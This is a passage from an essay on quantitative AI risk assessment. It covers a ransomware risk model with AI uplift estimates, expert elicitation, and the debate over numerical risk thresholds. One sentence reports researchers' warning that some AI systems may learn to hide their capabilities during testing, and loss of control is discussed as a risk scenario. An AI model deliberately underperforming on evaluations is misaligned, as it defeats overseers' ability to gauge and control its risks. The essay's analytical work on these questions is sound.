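| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

They estimated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of nine steps: getting in, running malicious code, gaining an administrator's powers, finding the important systems, spreading to other machines, collecting data, staying in contact with the malware, sending the data out and encrypting the files. In that order, the calculation is

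0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

The expected damage is then 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are weak. Murray and colleagues got ten gangs by starting with 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks using ransomware operators' services, and assuming that about 200 were gangs of this size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this kind, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that group got in through software flaws. They had estimates of 150, 350 and 400 for the number of attempts, and chose 200. The figure of 350 came from reports of three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, which would give a gang about 35 successes, but a gang in the finished model has only 13.

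They could check only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were in the business earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The reported figure for 2024 was $813 million, which is good agreement for such a rough model.

Next, Murray and colleagues estimated how AI would change each input. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). Nine security experts estimated what each input would become if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of specialist. They also asked these simulated experts for estimates on the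 ransomware scenario, with the following results.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely damage per year | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely damage roughly doubles between the rows, while the damage within the first row is uncertain by a factor of about 200. Engineers expect a comparison to be more reliable than a total, but this one may not be. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated ones did, by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of the attack steps but disagreed about the number of attacks and the damage from each. The baseline comes from crime data and the increase from opinion, so their errors do not cancel.

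The shape of the estimates distorted another comparison, in which current AI seemed to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges those experts gave. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which raise the mean. If a baseline's mean is 2.7 times its median and the estimate with AI has the same median but is symmetrical, AI appears to cut the mean risk by 63% only because the upper tail is missing.

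Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with relative questions such as which risks to tackle first. Their results give limited support for this use, because no single input drove the increase across the nine scenarios and the attack steps that AI helped most varied between scenarios.

### Whether the engineers' conditions hold

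Rankings from a PRA are most reliable when the estimates being compared share the same errors. For example, a mistake about the number of ransomware gangs equally affects the estimates for two safeguards against those gangs. Ranking ransomware against espionage is less reliable because their baselines come from different evidence. An error in how much AI helps with each step of an attack also grows with the number of steps, as in Carlsmith's argument.

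The lists are also incomplete. Murray and colleagues chose attacks that were already common, and say that their method cannot cover wholly new ones. Known kinds of attack are hard to estimate too if nobody carries them out yet. An amateur's attack on a uranium plant, for example, has a baseline of zero, so the analyst cannot use the safer method of multiplying a baseline by a relative increase and must guess an absolute frequency.

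Failure data exist for ransomware, although criminals rarely report their failures and companies often hide attacks. There are no failure data for loss of control over AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot study, acknowledges that the first models must rely heavily on experts and that the NRC also uses expert judgement. However, nuclear experts usually fill gaps in a model that has many measured failure rates.

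AI risk differs from reactor risk mainly because people respond to what happens. After police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, the average ransom its partners collected fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. Responses can also undo a safeguard's benefit. Among companies of roughly the size in the model, 29% of ransomware attacks began with a software flaw and 30% with stolen passwords. If better software closes the first route, some gangs will switch to the second. The ransomware model would then show a large improvement even though the total damage hardly changed.

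A critic made a related objection in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method. The method is static, but the number of attacks may rise sharply if they become very profitable, or defenders may spend more once their losses grow. The critic asked whether experts would do better to estimate the yearly damage from a new model directly. Krys, one of the researchers behind the method, agreed that this was probably its biggest drawback, but doubted that a direct estimate would be more accurate. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with later events.

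AI systems also change over time. SaferAI's model can accept a new benchmark score when a better AI appears, but once an AI solves every task, the benchmark cannot measure further progress. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a test can show that a system has an ability, but a failed test does not show that the ability is absent. They also note that some systems may learn to hide what they can do. Diesel generators do not pose this problem, because they cannot deliberately perform worse during an inspection.

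### Which decisions need a level

Some decisions about AI require only a comparison, while others depend on how large the risk is.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Which of two equally expensive safeguards to add | A ranking of their effects |
| Whether a new version is more dangerous than the last | The direction of the change |
| Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | A risk difference, in deaths or dollars |
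| Whether a model adds too much risk to release | A risk difference and a limit |
| Whether the overall risk is acceptable | The total and a limit |

In the ransomware model, the first decision is much easier than the third. If one safeguard cuts the gangs' chance of getting in by 25% and another cuts the number of attempts by 15%, the first safeguard is better whether there is one gang or 40. But if it costs $10 million a year, whether it is worth buying depends on the number of gangs. It prevents $26 million of damage with ten gangs, but only $2.6 million with one.

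Comparing the risk with and without a company's model also falls between a ranking and an estimate of total risk. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, asked experts about self-spreading malware that uses AI. When the experts assumed that the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI recommended on this basis that companies test for the capability and consider safeguards. Deciding how much to spend on safeguards also requires the absolute probabilities, because a rise from 1% to 3% adds at least $200 million in expected damage, while a rise from 10% to 30% adds at least $2 billion. The experts also disagreed about which policies would reduce the risk most.

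Comparing each new version of a model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each version is 20% more dangerous than the last and the company accepts each increase as small, the tenth new version is about six times as dangerous as the original. Only a limit on the absolute level of risk would prevent this.

### Numerical limits

AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead of risks. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, covered harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum probability for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports an emerging consensus among its members on the main thresholds for cyberattacks. Companies must also consider how much their models help defenders, and weighing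 that benefit against the harm requires a common unit.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express risk estimates in numbers, as verbal scores or as a matrix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no specific guidance on how to present such estimates so that they are useful to decision-makers and still show the uncertainty. It also warns against adopting simplified scores too early, because one risk may involve many interacting scenarios.

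Some researchers want numerical estimates of AI risk or numerical limits on it. In May 2025 the Guardian reported that the physicist Max Tegmark had urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' thresholds and looks for a numerical limit that could cover them all, or a procedure for deriving one. For misuse, it proposes limits on expected harm and applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events whose probabilities depend on one another. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), discusses both scenario models and Bayesian networks and says the results of scenario models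 could inform thresholds.

Murray and colleagues make the main case for estimating AI risk numerically. They argue that a company that measures only capabilities cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Publishing the estimates also lets experts find exactly which input they disagree about. A limit set in dollars or deaths would apply equally to two companies even if they used different tests. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe can be useful even if it is imprecise. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths means 5,000 expected deaths, and if that estimate is ten times too high, the expected number is still 500.

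The case against thresholds rests largely on the uncertainty of the estimates. Suppose a regulator limited the expected damage from the ransomware scenario to $500 million a year. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely figure is $103 million, which would pass. If the regulator wanted 95% confidence, the same estimate would fail, because its 95th percentile is $1.7 billion. The human experts' figures would make failure more likely still. A company could therefore influence the result by choosing the statistic or the experts, much as a nuclear plant's owner can refine a PRA until it passes.

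Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected value, but a society can recover from the first far more easily. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly and that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability of exceeding a given loss. A regulator could set a separate limit for each level of severity, but the limits for the most severe outcomes would depend on the least reliable estimates.

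Thresholds are hardest to apply to loss of control. If a government allowed a one in a million chance per year of an existential catastrophe from AI, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070, or about 1 in 1,000 a year, would be a thousand times the limit. The lowest estimate from a reviewer would be about 1/250 of the limit. Uncertainty matters little when every credible estimate falls on the same side of a limit, but these fall far on both sides, and no record of past failures can show which is closer to the truth.

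In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions. Testers can check whether a model solves a hacking task, but nobody can directly observe its expected harm. The capability threshold would still depend on the risk model. With a risk limit of $150 million a year, the most likely figures in the ransomware model would put the threshold between the best AI of October 2025 and one that solves every benchmark task. If there were 20 gangs instead of ten, the best AI of October 2025 would already be over the threshold.
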